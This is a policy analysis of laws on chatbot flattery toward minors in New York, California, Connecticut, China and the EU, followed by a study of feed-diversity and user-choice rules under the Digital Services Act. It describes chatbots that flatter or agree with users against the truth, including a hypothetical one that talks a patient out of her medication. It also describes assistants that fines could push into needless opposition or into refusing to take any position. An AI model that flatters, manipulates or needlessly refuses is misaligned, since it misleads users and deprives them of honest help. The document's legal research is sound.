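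California's governor approved Adam's Law on 10 September. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop their companion chatbots from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), usually known as SB 5, dates from 27 May, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). It treats "excessively praising" a minor as one of several manipulative techniques, but only where the technique is intended to prolong the conversation. *SB 5 in Five* (2026), by the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, likens Connecticut's rules for minors to those in Washington's chatbot law, which also bars excessive praise meant to foster attachment or prolong use.

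| | New York | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | Flattery or sycophancy | Praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | Excessive praise intended to extend the interaction |
| The company's duty | Not to provide the feature | Reasonable measures to prevent it | Measures that meet or exceed industry standards |
| Tools covered | Generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation | Human-like chatbots that can sustain a relationship | Human-like chatbots that can sustain a relationship |
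| Main exemptions | Customer service, research and technical tools that cannot discuss anything else; internal business tools | Tools only for staff at work or for use in higher education; smart speakers and video games | Business, education and health tools, video games, smart speakers and narrow task-specific tools, on conditions |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Public prosecutors; children who suffer actual harm, or their parents | Attorney general |
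| Penalties | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages, repayment of profits and destruction of data and algorithms | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional; damages in private suits | No sum in these provisions; a breach counts as an unfair trade practice |
| In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

New York's law covers the most products. A general assistant such as ChatGPT holds an ongoing conversation and cannot use the law's exemption for research tools because it will talk about anything. The California and Connecticut laws depend on whether a product can sustain a relationship, and a general assistant that remembers past chats may well be able to. Connecticut also exempts a firm that supplies a model to another business without solely determining how that business uses it. So if an app built on someone else's model flatters a child,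 the app's owner is responsible, even though the flattery may have come from training that only the supplier controls.

The laws differ just as much in the care they demand. New York bans a feature that produces flattery "at any point" in a conversation, even if the company tried hard to prevent it. California and Connecticut require good precautions, so a single flattering reply is not necessarily a breach. In California, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. From 2029 an independent auditor must also check its compliance, although firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. Families can sue over the flattery clause, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

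The penalties in California and New York are hard to compare. In California, the maximum for a negligent failure that affected 1,000 children would be $5 million. New York's higher figure applies per violation, and the law doesn't specify whether each flattering reply is a separate violation.

### A clause about truth that did not survive

None of these three provisions mentions whether what the chatbot agreed with was true, though an earlier version of Connecticut's did. The April committee bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion that could foreseeably put validating the user's beliefs, preferences or desires above factual accuracy or the user's safety, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5 An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The bill would also have allowed penalties of up to $25,000 and let families sue. The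 Connecticut General Assembly then replaced the entire text by amendment, and the enacted law has none of these features. Some later commentary still describes the older version, including a September survey by Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*.

The lost clause came closest to the position that this section began with. The difference shows in three conversations with a 16-year-old, judged on the wording alone:

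| | New York | California | Connecticut as enacted | Connecticut's dropped clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She says antibiotics cure flu, and the tool agrees in order to please her | Forbidden if "sycophancy" includes plain agreement | Probably allowed, since it has not praised her | Allowed | Forbidden |
| She shares an ordinary poem, and the tool calls it a masterpiece | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden only if meant to keep her talking | Unclear, since a poem's quality is not a plain fact |
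| She solves a hard problem, and the tool congratulates her warmly | Unclear, since the law does not define flattery | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The antibiotics case could do the most damage, but it contains no compliment. California's wording works well for the other two, because judging whether praise is proportionate requires looking at what the user has done. But a rule about praise leaves out much of what researchers mean by sycophancy, and a company could comply by training its chatbot to agree with users without praising them.

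A clause about truth has its own problems. A model that makes the same mistake for every user is wrong but not sycophantic, and because Connecticut's draft used the word "prioritizing", a court would have had to distinguish error from sycophancy. In *Unpacking SB5* (2026), lawyers at DLA Piper also expected the references to beliefs and factual accuracy to invite free-speech challenges and accusations of political bias.

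Fining only unwarranted agreement could also push a tool towards opposition that nobody asked for. Suppose any wrong answer brings a company one complaint, and wrongly agreeing also brings an expected fine as bad for the company as two complaints. Wrong agreement is then three times as bad for the company as wrong objection. If the tool cannot tell who is right, the company does best to have it agree only when the user is more than 75% likely to be right, compared with 50% without the fine. When it had no other evidence, the tool would object to a user who is right 70% of the time. In general, an expected fine equivalent to f complaints puts the threshold at (1 + f)/(2 + f).

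Companies already have a bias toward agreement, since users tend to rate agreeable answers higher. A modest fine might only cancel that bias. A large one might produce a contrarian assistant, or one that avoids the risk by never taking a position. A regulator could guard against both by measuring inappropriate pushback as well as inappropriate agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues do, but none of the three laws requires this.

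### When the assistant may not have an opinion

New York's law goes further than banning flattery. Its list of 12 unsafe features also includes generating outputs "framed as the covered AI companion's personal opinions or emotional appeals", even if the user asks for them. Suppose the student with the exam is 16 and asks the assistant what it thinks of her plan. The law bars it from answering "I love it", which could be flattery as well as opinion, but also from answering "I think this is a mistake", which a supporter of honest disagreement would want it to say.

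The ban covers the form of an answer, not its substance. The assistant can still tell a student that people who sleep four hours remember less of what they study. It also seems to be allowed to argue against her plan if she asks it to and it doesn't present the argument as its own view. So on questions of fact, a company can comply by rewording the assistant's answers.

Honest disagreement is harder when no fact settles the matter. If the student asks whether she was right to stop speaking to a friend, an assistant that thinks she behaved badly has to say so without expressing a view, and the safe answer is a neutral list of how different people might see it. Cheng and colleagues found their best-known effects in this kind of conversation, where a single exchange with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. New York's approach removes flattery from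 these conversations but also makes honest objection difficult.

Two of the law's other prohibitions have a similar double effect. A chatbot may not imply that it is an authority figure to the user or has a professional relationship with her, and correcting people is a large part of what a tutor or coach does. It also may not use personal information she gave it in an earlier session or more than 12 hours earlier. This second rule removes one source of sycophancy, since giving models a short profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement in every model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested. But it also prevents the assistant from reminding her that she tried sleeping four hours last month and failed the test.

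Legislators evidently wanted to stop children from mistaking a program for a person. That is a reasonable aim, but it is different from making the program's answers honest. The bill also leaves companies unsure what they may do. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Jim Steyer, who runs the children's media group Common Sense Media, called the bill "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country".

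### China and the European Union

China's internet regulator addressed a related problem in draft rules on what it calls anthropomorphic AI, published on 27 December 2025 and described in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The main definition in the rules has no age limit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as a move beyond controlling online content and towards preventing addiction and other psychological harm. It thought the effect would depend heavily on whether the rules covered only companion products or virtually all chatbots.

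The final Interim Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, reported that five government departments issued them. They apply to services that simulate a person's character and style of communication while offering emotional care, companionship or support, according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Exemptions include work assistants and services for education and research, so the rules are closer to a regulation of companion products than of all chatbots. The main duties are to detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and curb addictive use. A service that uses flattery to keep a lonely person talking for hours could breach the duty to curb addictive use. The rules would not cover a work assistant that tells a manager her budget is flawless.

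The European Union's AI Act has no clause on flattery, but Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans some manipulative systems for users of any age. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if she then makes a decision she would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

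Most flattery would pass this test. An assistant that praises the student's four-hour nights may change her decision, but a lower mark is probably not significant harm, and a company can argue that the praise was a side effect of training and not a purposeful technique. The case would be much stronger against a chatbot that a company had tuned to win users' trust and that talked a patient out of taking her medication by agreeing with her every doubt. Article 5 therefore offers some protection against the worst results of sycophancy, but its burden of proof makes it poorly suited to everyday flattery.

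### The nearest thing to a duty to disagree

None of these laws requires an assistant to contradict a user who is wrong. The 12 state laws that Tobey and colleagues compare share four themes: disclosure that the chatbot is not human, protection for minors, help in a crisis, and limits on posing as a mental health professional. Neither these themes nor the main duties that the IAPP lists for China include a general duty to disagree.

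Two narrow duties come close to requiring disagreement, and both protect adults. All 12 states require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to crisis services. A chatbot that follows such a protocol does not go along with what the user proposes. Connecticut also requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human or contradicting a notice that it is not, even when the user insists that it is a person.

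In both cases the legislature knew the right answer in advance, for example that a chatbot is not a human being, and could write it into the statute. A general duty to correct false beliefs would require somebody to decide what is true in each case. Legislators have so far preferred banning ways of speaking, such as flattery, to setting up a body to do that.

### Why the flattery rules stop at 18

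A White House executive order of December 2025 discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), says that several states focused on minors because of this exception. The deaths of several teenagers after long conversations with chatbots had also drawn attention to the young. The objection from paternalism has little force when the user is a child, since adults routinely restrict children's choices for their own good.

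The evidence on who is harmed gives little reason to limit a ban on flattery to minors. JCOTS found documented emotional harm among adults as well as minors, and only limited research on minors. It also doubts that lawmakers can usefully separate companions from other chatbots, citing a British government study in which only 5% of the people who turned to AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship.

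The existing laws will have some effect on adults too. New York allows a company to offer the listed features only after it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. A user's own statement that she is an adult is not enough, so the ban on flattery also protects an adult until she passes such a check. California lets a company skip age checks if it treats every user as a child. Few companies are likely to choose that, because the default settings for children include a two-hour daily limit on chatting.

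A ban written for adults would have to allow for flattery they knowingly ask for. A novelist may want a character who flatters, and someone rehearsing a wedding speech may want only encouragement. Instead of a ban, JCOTS suggests requiring companies to provide a default model "with limited sycophancy", which users could change by creating an account. The commission also notes that a warm, affirming tone can give some people room to reflect on themselves, and they could still choose that tone under this rule. But if users behaved like those in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, about half of those who tried both versions might switch back to the flattering one.

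The ban would also need firmer legal ground, because the exception for child safety would not cover it and a rule on what software may say to adults faces a harder test under the First Amendment. The attorneys general may not need a new law for the worst cases if courts accept their view that sycophancy can already be an unfair or deceptive practice. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. A ruling in the states' favour could give adults some protection without a legislature having to define flattery.

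Under a law for minors, a company that cannot control its chatbot's flattery can turn minors away. California expects some companies to do this and asks them only to check ages and publish how they do so. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter California bill in 2025, he feared it would amount to a ban on children's use of such tools. A company cannot turn away adults without closing the product, so a rule that covered adults would force it to change how the model behaves. Such a rule would do more about sycophancy than current laws do, but companies would have more reason to fight it. Enforcing it would also take staff. JCOTS warns that attorneys general are often short of resources and that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law.

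## The case for requiring diversity in recommendations

People who want a diversity rule for feeds worry more about society than about the individual user, whom a ban on flattery protects. They argue that a democracy needs its citizens to come across views they did not look for and to share some experiences, and that feeds built from individual choices provide too little of both.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, made this argument in *Republic.com* (2001) and again in *Republic.com 2.0* (2007) and *#Republic* (2017). Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* (2009) summarises his case for "unchosen" and "sometimes disliked" encounters with other ideas. Streets and parks produce such encounters by chance. Newspapers and broadcasters, which Sunstein calls general-interest intermediaries, did the same in the twentieth century. A newspaper reader looking for the football results had to turn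 past the foreign news, whereas a personalised feed can take her straight to the results.

Some of Sunstein's evidence comes from American courts. The votes of Democratic and Republican appointees differed by 10 percent on mixed panels and by 30 percent on panels where all the judges came from one side. But judges on a panel argue with each other and have to decide a case together, which is much stronger contact than scrolling past an opponent's post.

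In *#Republic*, Cass Sunstein also sees a market failure, according to a review published by the Richmond Fed. People pass on what they learn, so part of the benefit of reading goes to others. Suppose a voter would need ten minutes to read an article about the city budget, and she values that time at €3. The article is worth €2 to her and €1 to each of three friends she would tell about it. She skips it, although the four of them would have gained €5 in total from €3 worth of her time. The reviewer doubts that this matters much in practice, because her friends can read the article themselves. But her vote also affects her friends, and they can't cast it for her.

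Shared exposure and varied exposure are different goals. Three neighbours could each get a varied feed without having a single item in common, while people in a country with only one state channel share plenty of experience but get no variety. A rule requiring a mix in each person's feed would provide variety but not shared exposure.

### What the diversity is for

How diverse a feed should be depends on what the diversity is meant to achieve. In *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018) set out three possible aims, each from a different theory of democracy.

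| | What the feed should do | How to tell whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Widen each user's choice and let her control the feed | Satisfaction, awareness of the options, use of the settings |
| Deliberative | Bring the main arguments about the cap into contact | Engagement with opposing views, references across political lines |
| Adversarial | Give prominence to people the debate leaves out, such as tenants without a contract | Visibility of minority voices, political participation |

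A feed with five posts from the landlords' association and five from the tenants' union would do well by the deliberative standard. It would do badly by the adversarial standard, because both organisations already dominate the debate. It would also do badly by the liberal standard if the user wanted to read about something else. A regulator who requires diversity therefore has to choose a theory of democracy, or at least a formula that implies one.

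*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) builds on a later version of this scheme with four theories (liberal, participatory, deliberative and critical) and leaves the choice among them to each media company. A law covering every feed would make that choice for all of them, whereas a newspaper makes it only for its own readers.

Helberger and colleagues do not choose one kind of diversity either. They expect the market to supply liberal diversity and some deliberative diversity, since repetitive recommendations bore people. They cite a Dutch survey of 1,400 people in which most respondents valued being broadly informed, though they expected this less from social media than from online news and public broadcasters. Companies have the least reason to supply adversarial diversity, which Helberger and colleagues would leave mainly to public-service and non-profit media. This is a problem for supporters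 of a mandate, because the kind of diversity that most needs a mandate requires a deliberately unbalanced feed, and few people would trust a government to decide whom the feed should favour.

The charge of paternalism applies here too, and Helberger and colleagues answer it by distinguishing between methods. Showing a user how one-sided her reading has been helps her reflect on it. Adding categories to her feed by default is more troubling, even if the company does so openly, because people follow defaults without thinking. She should therefore be able to reset the default. The researchers rule out secretly re-ranking her feed, even for a good cause. However, the users who most need variety may be the first to reset the default.

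### Calculating the diversity of a feed

A regulator that has chosen a goal still needs a number. The usual starting point is entropy, which measures how evenly a feed's items are spread across categories. If a share p of the items falls in each category, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Shannon entropy is 0 when every item has the same viewpoint. It is highest when each viewpoint has an equal share, which gives 1.58 bits for three viewpoints.

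Take a tenant who supports the rent cap. Her ten-item feed draws on posts for the cap, posts against it, and posts for a compromise that would cap rents only in older buildings. The recommender system estimates her chance of clicking on each post. For the posts in favour these chances are 30%, 28%, 26% and so on, falling two points at a time. The best three posts against the cap have 17%, 13% and 11%, and the best three for the compromise have 15%, 12% and 10%. The ten likeliest clicks are eight posts in favour and one of each other kind. The feed's entropy is

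−(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.92 bits

The company re-ranks the posts by dropping the weakest of the posts in favour, then adding the best unused post from another viewpoint, and repeating these two steps.

| For / against / compromise | Entropy (bits) | Expected clicks | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 1 / 1 | 0.92 | 2.16 | none |
| 7 / 2 / 1 | 1.16 | 2.13 | 1% |
| 6 / 2 / 2 | 1.37 | 2.07 | 4% |
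| 5 / 3 / 2 | 1.49 | 1.98 | 8% |
| 4 / 3 / 3 | 1.57 | 1.86 | 14% |

Each swap loses more clicks than the one before and adds less diversity. The first two swaps achieve about 70% of the possible gain for 30% of the loss, so a moderate target would lose far fewer clicks than an even split. Clicks are also the company's measure of relevance. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users did not prefer the political posts its algorithm picked for them, so the tenant may lose less than the company does.

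A rule can change what she sees more easily than what she reads. Posts from the other two viewpoints rise from 20% to 60% of her feed, but only from 15% to 42% of her expected clicks. Entropy also doesn't depend on the order of the posts, so a company could meet a target by putting the unwelcome ones at the bottom of the feed, which few people reach.

Entropy treats any two viewpoints as equally different. A regulator could instead place them on a scale, say 0 for supporting the cap, ½ for the compromise and 1 for opposing it, and average the distance between all 45 pairs of posts. The original feed scores 0.28 and the 4/3/3 feed 0.50. But a feed with five posts for the cap, five against and none for the compromise scores highest, at 0.56, although its entropy is only 1 bit, less than that of the 6/2/2 feed. Choosing average distance would look like a technical detail, but it would reward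 companies for leaving out the middle.

The choice of categories matters even more than the formula. Suppose a feed has two posts each on rents, schools, hospitals, transport and crime, all by supporters of the same party. Its topic entropy is 2.32 bits, the maximum for five topics, but its viewpoint entropy is zero. Topics are less controversial than viewpoints and easier for software to label, so a company that could choose its own categories would probably choose topics.

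### China's campaign against "information cocoons"

China has gone furthest in telling platforms to vary what they recommend. Article 12 of its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022, encourages platforms to remove repeated content and spread similar items out (translated in full in Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*). The previous year's draft would have made this compulsory (translated in Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2021, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Opinion-seeking Draft)*). The final rules have two articles on penalties for breaking specific duties, and neither mentions Article 12.

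Other articles require platforms to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and to present matching information on front pages, in lists of trending searches and in pop-up windows. Platforms may not distribute news from organisations outside the range set by the state. They must also let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the interest tags used to make them.

Enforcement has concentrated on information cocoons, a term Sunstein also uses for situations in which people hear only what they choose. Simmons & Simmons' *A further move in AI regulation* (2022) reported plans for a first campaign in March 2022. According to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024), four government departments began a larger campaign on 12 November 2024, which also covered issues such as price discrimination and the treatment of delivery workers.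 The deadline for platforms was 14 February 2025.

The campaign came with a checklist. Cai's *"清朗行动"视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a guide for companies by a Chinese law firm, goes through it item by item. Platforms had to make recommendations more varied by removing duplicates and spreading out similar content, which Article 12 had only encouraged. They could not force users to pick interests when signing up. They had to reduce similar content when a user clicked "not interested", and document their methods and results for inspectors.

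By May 2025, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences, and the social shopping app Xiaohongshu had added an "Explore More" button. Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms*, also quotes an official who admitted that some features did not work well and that feeds still fell short of public expectations. Eighteen months later, commentators were still complaining that the products did not match the rules. One commentator quoted by Peng (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for Society's Addiction to Scrolling?* for the state-run *Beijing Review*, asked why the switch for personalised recommendations could not be on the first screen.

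These rules do not require a variety of opinions. A feed that moved from cooking to football to basketball would satisfy the checklist, and the duty to promote mainstream values pushes political content towards a single viewpoint. China's rules therefore favour the feed in the earlier example that scored 2.32 bits on topics and zero on viewpoints.

### Rules that promote particular providers

European media law has long regulated a simpler recommender, the on-screen programme guide. Helberger and colleagues cite an EU directive that let member states regulate how these guides present channels, partly so that public broadcasters would get a prominent place. They see the directive as a precedent for regulating other recommenders.

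Later laws apply similar ideas to streaming. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as revised in 2018, requires on-demand services to fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works and to give those works prominence. Britain's Media Act 2024 requires major smart-TV platforms to give public broadcasters' apps appropriate prominence. Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 lets the broadcasting regulator set conditions on how easy Canadian programmes are to find.

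These rules select programmes by who made them or where they were made. A streaming service could fill 30% of its catalogue with European crime dramas and have no political diversity. If a public broadcaster has its own duty to be impartial, giving it prominence indirectly brings viewers a range of views. Prominence rules fit the other half of Sunstein's argument better, because people are more likely to have seen the same things if every television in the country opens with the same news service near the top.

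The European Media Freedom Act comes closer to a right to diversity. The CMPF, a European research centre on media pluralism, explains that Article 3 requires member states to respect people's right of access to a plurality of editorially independent media. This duty falls on governments and does not cover the mix of content in a feed.

### The risks that large platforms must assess

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with feeds directly. Under Articles 34 and 35, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, as the European Board for Digital Services (2026) describes. The risks include harm to freedom of expression and media pluralism, as PPC Land notes, and to civic discourse and elections. Companies must consider how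 the design of their recommender systems affects these risks, and Article 35 lists adapting those systems among the possible remedies. (Separate duties, in Articles 27 and 38, concern disclosure and a feed without profiling.)

In theory, a regulator could use this to require viewpoint diversity. If a platform's own data showed that its feed hid one side of an election debate, the company would have to act, and showing more of that side might be the obvious remedy. But neither the law nor any official guidance sets a required level of diversity. The Board's second annual report, published on 1 July 2026, lists what platforms do without calling any of it good practice, and states that it should not be treated as guidance on compliance.

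Companies have not volunteered a standard. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the civil-society organisations Liberties and EPD, examines the risk reports of Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and X. Most of the analysis in those reports concerned disinformation and other misuse by "bad actors", with little on pluralism or the marginalisation of minority voices. None of the reports gave a measure of exposure diversity. Liberties and EPD campaign for stronger enforcement, but it is easy to check that the reports lack this measure. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether a change to the feed made it more diverse.

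The European Commission has used Articles 34 and 35 against a recommender system, though for a different reason. On 6 November 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", in which watching one kind of video leads to a user being shown more and more of it. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* lists sadness, isolation and body image as examples of harmful content. Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and can still contest them. It risks a fine of up to 6% of its global annual turnover.

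The remedies might not widen the range of opinion users see. ChinaTechNews' *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that the Commission wants the feed to rely more on users' explicit preferences, with better controls and regular testing. This liberal kind of diversity would help a teenager who wants to stop seeing videos about dieting, but someone who explicitly prefers her own party's videos could end up with a narrower feed. The case still matters for a future diversity rule because, according to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026), it has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

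| Rule | What it does to a feed | Does it require a mix of viewpoints? |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2022 provisions | Give mainstream values prominence; encourage less repetition | No |
| China's 2024–25 campaign | Required less repetition and more user control | No, only variety of content |
| European, British and Canadian prominence rules | Promote public broadcasters or domestic works | No |
| DSA Articles 34 and 35 | Make large platforms assess and reduce risks, including to pluralism | Not expressly, though a remedy could |

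All of them stop short of the US fairness doctrine, which once obliged broadcasters to air contrasting views on controversial issues.

### Who picks the categories

A rule on viewpoint diversity needs a list of viewpoints, and whoever writes the list decides which opinions count. In the rent debate, some people want to abolish private landlords. A regulator could count them as supporters of the cap or as a fourth viewpoint. The 4/3/3 feed reaches 99% of the maximum entropy with three categories, but only 79% if the regulator adds a fourth that the feed leaves out. An official could therefore make a lawful feed unlawful by adding a viewpoint to the list, or protect a feed that omits a movement's views by keeping them off the list. Once a government has a say in the make-up of feeds, it can also require them to promote particular views, as China does with its duty to promote mainstream values.

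Defenders can reply that somebody already chooses what users see. A feed that ranks posts by engagement favours some opinions over others, and its designers answer to shareholders. Reviglio, Bleyer-Simon and Verza (2025) call this influence "opinion power" and describe how EU policymakers first left it to self-regulation because they presumed platforms were neutral. Helberger and colleagues add that the European Court of Human Rights has held that free expression may require a state to take positive measures, not only to refrain from interfering. On this view, public categories are preferable because people can see and criticise them, unlike private ones.

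The state could also leave the list to the platforms. It could require each large platform to choose a conception of diversity, publish its categories and results, let outside researchers check them, and give users a way to reset the feed. This would combine the freedom that *Recommenders with a mission* gives media companies with the openness that Helberger and colleagues demand.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that leaving feeds alone is neutral, but a less convincing defence of a mandate. People can leave a platform whose categories they dislike more easily than they can escape a national rule, and only the state can back its categories with fines. If platforms choose the categories instead, they can choose topics and score well on diversity without changing the range of opinion. A regulator could avoid judging opinions by requiring a mix of independently owned publishers,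 which is easier to verify and closer to traditional media law. However, those publishers may all share an opinion, such as opposing the rent cap.

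## The case for disclosure and user choice

A regulator who distrusts both an official list of viewpoints and a platform's own list can let users choose which viewpoints they see. On this view, the law should make opposing viewpoints easy to find and require tools to disclose how they decide what to show, but do nothing more. A tenant who wants to hear only from supporters of the rent cap may do so, as long as she has a real alternative.

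Letting users choose, unlike mandating disagreement, also helps them interpret the objections they get. Someone who turns on a devil's-advocate system knows it would have objected to anything she wrote, so she can weigh its reasons without assuming she was wrong. A user who never chose that setting may think the tool has found a mistake. Users also want different things at different times. A student may want harsh criticism of an essay but reassurance the night before an exam, and she can tell when she wants each better than a regulator can.

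### Articles 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act

The EU has written this position into law for feeds. Article 27 of its *Digital Services Act* requires online platforms that use recommender systems to set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of those systems and any options users have to change them. Platforms must explain which criteria are most significant and why some count for more than others. A platform that ranked posts about the rent cap mainly by the tenant's past clicks would have to disclose that, but it could keep ranking them that way.

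Article 27 does not require a platform to offer any ranking options. If a platform offers several, users must be able to select one and change their choice at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the service where the ranking happens.

Article 38 adds a duty for the very large platforms and search engines that must assess systemic risks. They must offer at least one option not based on profiling for each recommender system. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict her interests. Companies usually comply by offering a feed of posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Article 25 supports both duties by forbidding platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

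### Bits of Freedom against Meta

Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling when Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, sued Meta in September 2025. The dispute was about how hard those feeds were to find and keep. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), Meta had hidden the alternative behind a logo, and users who chose it lost direct access to features such as messaging. The apps also returned to the profiled feed at the start of each session and when users moved between sections.

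The District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025, four weeks before a Dutch parliamentary election. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains the court's reasoning that a user who chooses a feed without profiling does so deliberately, and does not deliberately undo that choice by tapping on another section. The court also said that making people choose again at every visit causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. It ordered Meta to preserve a Dutch user's choice when she changes section or closes the app, and to display the control clearly on the pages where it had been hard to reach. CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* reports a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

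Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election. It got an extension to 31 December and made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users kept the old interface until at least mid-March, which Meta blamed on bugs. On 10 March an appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the cap on the penalty to €10 million, which is less than an hour of Meta's revenue. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Bits of Freedom tested the apps for months, and its *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) concluded in August that the company now appears to comply with every order.

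So far the victory covers one country. Fabbri notes that the European Commission, the main enforcer against the largest platforms, has issued no official interpretation of the duty to make the control accessible. Meta says the question is for the Commission and other regulators to decide, not national courts. Other groups have filed similar complaints. In Germany, GFF (2025), a civil-liberties organisation, objected that Meta stopped users from making the alternative feed their default, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, argues that YouTube's option is counter-intuitive and hard to reach. The EU's data protection board (EDPB, 2025) sides with the campaigners on one point, advising platforms in its guidelines to present the options equally and not to nudge users towards the profiled one.

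The Amsterdam judgment shows that a right to choose depends heavily on where the button is placed, but it doesn't show that many people want to use it. In August 2025, almost three years after the Digital Services Act became law, the Commission was still inviting bids for research into how often users switch to a feed without profiling or change other settings.

### Whether the duties reach ChatGPT

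On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They point out that most people know ChatGPT as a chat interface, which does not necessarily search the web, and that it is still unsettled whether the chat function will ever be designated separately.

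The label "search engine" matters because several of the rules on user choice apply only to platforms.

| Rule | Does it bind ChatGPT as a search engine? |
|---|---|
| Article 25, no manipulative interfaces | No, it covers online platforms |
| Article 27, stated parameters and an accessible control | No, it covers online platforms |
| Article 38, an option without profiling | Only if ChatGPT uses a recommender system |
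| Articles 34 and 35, assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes, though how far this reaches ordinary chat is unsettled |
| Article 40, data for researchers | Yes |

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act names search engines, but the Act defines a recommender system as one "used by an online platform", as quoted in William Fry's *For you AI recommender systems and the Digital Services Act*. Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, considers it an open question when a chatbot contains a recommender system. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, he adds that the answer could matter a great deal to a business that adapts its replies to each user's conversations.

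If Article 38 covered personalised answers, OpenAI would have to offer a version of ChatGPT that answers without a profile of the user. That version might be less sycophantic, since profiles increased inappropriate agreement in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. ChatGPT already lets users switch its memory off, but because Article 27 does not cover search engines, its text would not require OpenAI to put that switch where people can see it.

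Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform*, before the designation, that ChatGPT is a hybrid, partly because it hosts custom GPTs, versions of the assistant that users configure and share. If the Commission came to treat that part of ChatGPT as a platform, Article 27 could apply to how it recommends them. Flattery itself fits better under Article 34, which lists serious negative consequences for mental well-being among the risks a company must assess. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for counting the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to examine.

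### Choice on television screens and in American law

From 8 May 2027, Article 20 of the European Media Freedom Act will give users a right to change the settings, including the defaults, of any device or interface that controls access to media services offering programmes. A viewer could move her preferred news channel to the front of her television's home screen, even if the manufacturer had sold that place to someone else. The right covers how a device arranges services, so it would not let her reorder the posts inside a social network.

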